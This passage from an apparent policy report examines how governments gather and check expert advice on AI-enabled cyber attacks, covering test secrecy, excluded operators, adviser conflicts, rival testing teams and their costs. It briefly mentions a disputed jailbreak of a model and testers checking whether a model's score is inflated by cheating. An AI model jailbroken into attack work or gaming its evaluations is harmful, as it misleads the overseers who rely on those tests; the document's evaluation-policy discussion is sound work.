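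Officials could fix much of this by adding one line under every figure stating who ran the test, on what, when, and whether anyone has repeated it.

### What does secrecy protect?

There is a good case for keeping some of the advice secret. Developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. Bailey told MPs that he could not disclose what individual firms had told the Bank about their preparedness. Publishing it would have shown criminals which bank to attack first. He instead gave the committee an overall assessment and said the Bank had worked through three scenarios.

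That argument covers tests and weak spots, but not the rules of procedure, such as who decides, how long they may take and how a company can appeal. The US framework for reviewing new models remains unpublished in its entirety. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what could go wrong. Officials could secretly give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

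The Center for American Progress firmly opposes the Trump administration, but it offers no evidence that officials have abused the process and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If officials did abuse the process, though, outsiders would have little chance of noticing, and honest officials would have no way to prove that they hadn't. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure, let courts review any restriction and perhaps keep the power to overrule a restriction itself. Court review takes time, so officials would need to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily during it.

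Publishing Amazon's report would not alone have settled the June dispute over Fable 5. Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do. Without one, publication would have given both sides more to argue about. Anthropic's proposed scale would address this by scoring a jailbreak zero out of four if a public tool can get the same result in reasonable time.

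Politics can distort advice too. The Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board during an investigation. In June 2026 Axios reported a deepening clash between Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI. Cairncross's head of policy was also planning to leave, which Axios said would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Nobody has shown that an adviser softened a finding to keep a job, though secrecy would make that hard to show.

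Fixed terms give advisers some protection. A governor of the Bank of England serves a single eight-year term, so Bailey could tell MPs in public that the safeguards on AI models "are known to be not universally reliable" without worrying about reappointment. But a government may be stuck for years with an adviser who turns out to be bad.

### Who is missing?

None of the eight witnesses at the two House hearings on AI and cyber security ran a hospital, a water company or a power grid. Among the 13 people who wrote, advised on or reviewed the National Academies consultation, Andrew Carney, whose agency funds health research, probably had the closest connection to hospitals. These are small samples, and some of the 13 have long experience of defending networks. But most professional network defenders work for organisations that can pay them well.

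Finance shows what operators add to the advice when they are consulted. The Bank of England's resilience group brought firms together with the NCSC and AISI in May 2026 and published guidance in June. One of Bailey's main warnings to MPs was that even if no criminal ever used AI, a surge in newly found flaws would force firms to install fixes faster, causing errors and outages. AISI's tests could not have revealed that risk. Bailey also noted that finance depends on energy and telecoms, so a supplier that nobody consulted could still disrupt well-prepared banks.

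Governments mostly give small firms advice and seldom ask them for any. Kendall and Jarvis pointed them to a free toolkit and to free insurance for small organisations that gain a basic security certificate. Woodward and Rogoyski admit they wrote from the viewpoint of states and large corporations, although millions of smaller businesses will "bear the brunt".

Many of the flaws AI finds are in open-source code. Mozilla's monthly fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, according to the BIS economists. Mozilla has paid staff, and it and the Linux Foundation signed July's joint statement on open-weight models. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings has no staff and no place among the signatories. Independent researchers are also losing income, because most of the programmes that reward them for finding flaws are cutting payments, as Aldasoro and colleagues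 note. They give an economic reason for governments to step in. A firm that finds and reports a flaw bears the cost, while everyone who uses the same code benefits, so firms will search and report too little.

Poorer countries can suffer serious harm without having much say in the advice. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of Costa Rica, which declared an emergency in 2022 after ransomware hit its government. The Paris Peace Forum quotes a consultation respondent who said that English-language and rich-country settings dominate the tests, so testers underestimate the risks elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but the respondent gave no measurements. Governments outside the rich world have some representation, since Kenya and India take part in international work on AI safety. But a nominee who comments on a draft report can't tell ministers at home how well a model attacks the systems their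 own ministries use unless someone tests it.

Governments could consult the people missing from this advice at little cost. Halstead and Righetti paid each participant in their survey on computer worms about $700. At that rate, paying a panel of 20 people from hospitals, water companies, small firms and open-source projects would cost about $14,000. Finding them would take time, since few have a policy office to respond to requests for advice.

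Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that governments encourage operators of systemic infrastructure, such as payment systems, to help test new models before release. Operators would notice problems that a laboratory misses, but every extra organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. Operators could instead supply realistic copies of their networks and let a government institute run the model.

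### What would better procedures cost?

Publishing advisers' interests is the easiest remedy. The National Academies name everyone who contributed to or reviewed a report, so a reader can see that Peter J. Weinberger works at Google. Woodward and Rogoyski declare no conflict of interest and include short career histories that show their time in industry and government. A government could ask advisers to disclose more, including shareholdings, consulting fees, research grants, and any model access that a company could withdraw. Some good advisers would refuse, and officials would have to decide whether they could do without them.

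An AI panel could publish its main estimate together with the reasons of anyone who rejected it, leaving out names if members feared pressure from an employer. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes how each member voted, and people accept the disagreement. Recording dissent costs little money, but a divided report is harder for a minister to present, which may be why officials tend to prefer a single view.

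Having two rival teams test each model would directly address the problem of copied figures. Both teams would get the same model, tasks and budget, and each would try to disprove the other's conclusion. One could look for the best attack the model can carry out, and the other for anything that inflates the score, such as cheating or help from the surrounding software. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success, or they would end up in a dispute like the one between the government and Anthropic in June.

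BIS estimates that ten runs of a long attack with a model as expensive as Mythos Preview would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per team, plus salaries. Three successes in ten runs would leave a range of plausible true success rates from about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in 40 runs would narrow that range to about 17% to 47%, but raise the cost to between $200,000 and $400,000. That is trivial for a government compared with the cost of a badly judged export order, but it could be a university group's whole grant. If AISI's much lower prices are right, a well-run university could afford the work, so it would be worth finding out why the two sets of prices differ.

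Governments can pay outsiders to test models, as long as they also arrange access, because testers who rely on a developer's goodwill for access are only partly independent. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country's own testing capacity, including training people to run it, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Ordinary grants arrive too slowly. A standing contract would avoid the delay by choosing testers before a model appears, though the government might have to pay them through quiet months. The testers would also depend on the government for income, so the contract should let them publish results that embarrass it.

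Of the possible remedies, governments seem least inclined to try reviewing advice later. An audit office or parliamentary committee could compare each important claim with what had happened a year on. In July 2026 Bailey told MPs that models had advanced faster than many experts expected. A review would show which experts had underestimated progress, and by how much. Reviewers would have to judge advisers by what they could have known at the time, or advisers would learn to avoid definite claims.

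The forecast in Kendall and Jarvis's letter would be a good one to check first. They told firms in April 2026 to plan for rapid increases over the next year, and a four-month doubling time implies an eightfold rise by April 2027. AISI could check that in an afternoon if it had the data. The data probably don't exist at the moment, because Mythos Preview had already solved the longest tasks in the suite that produced the doubling time.
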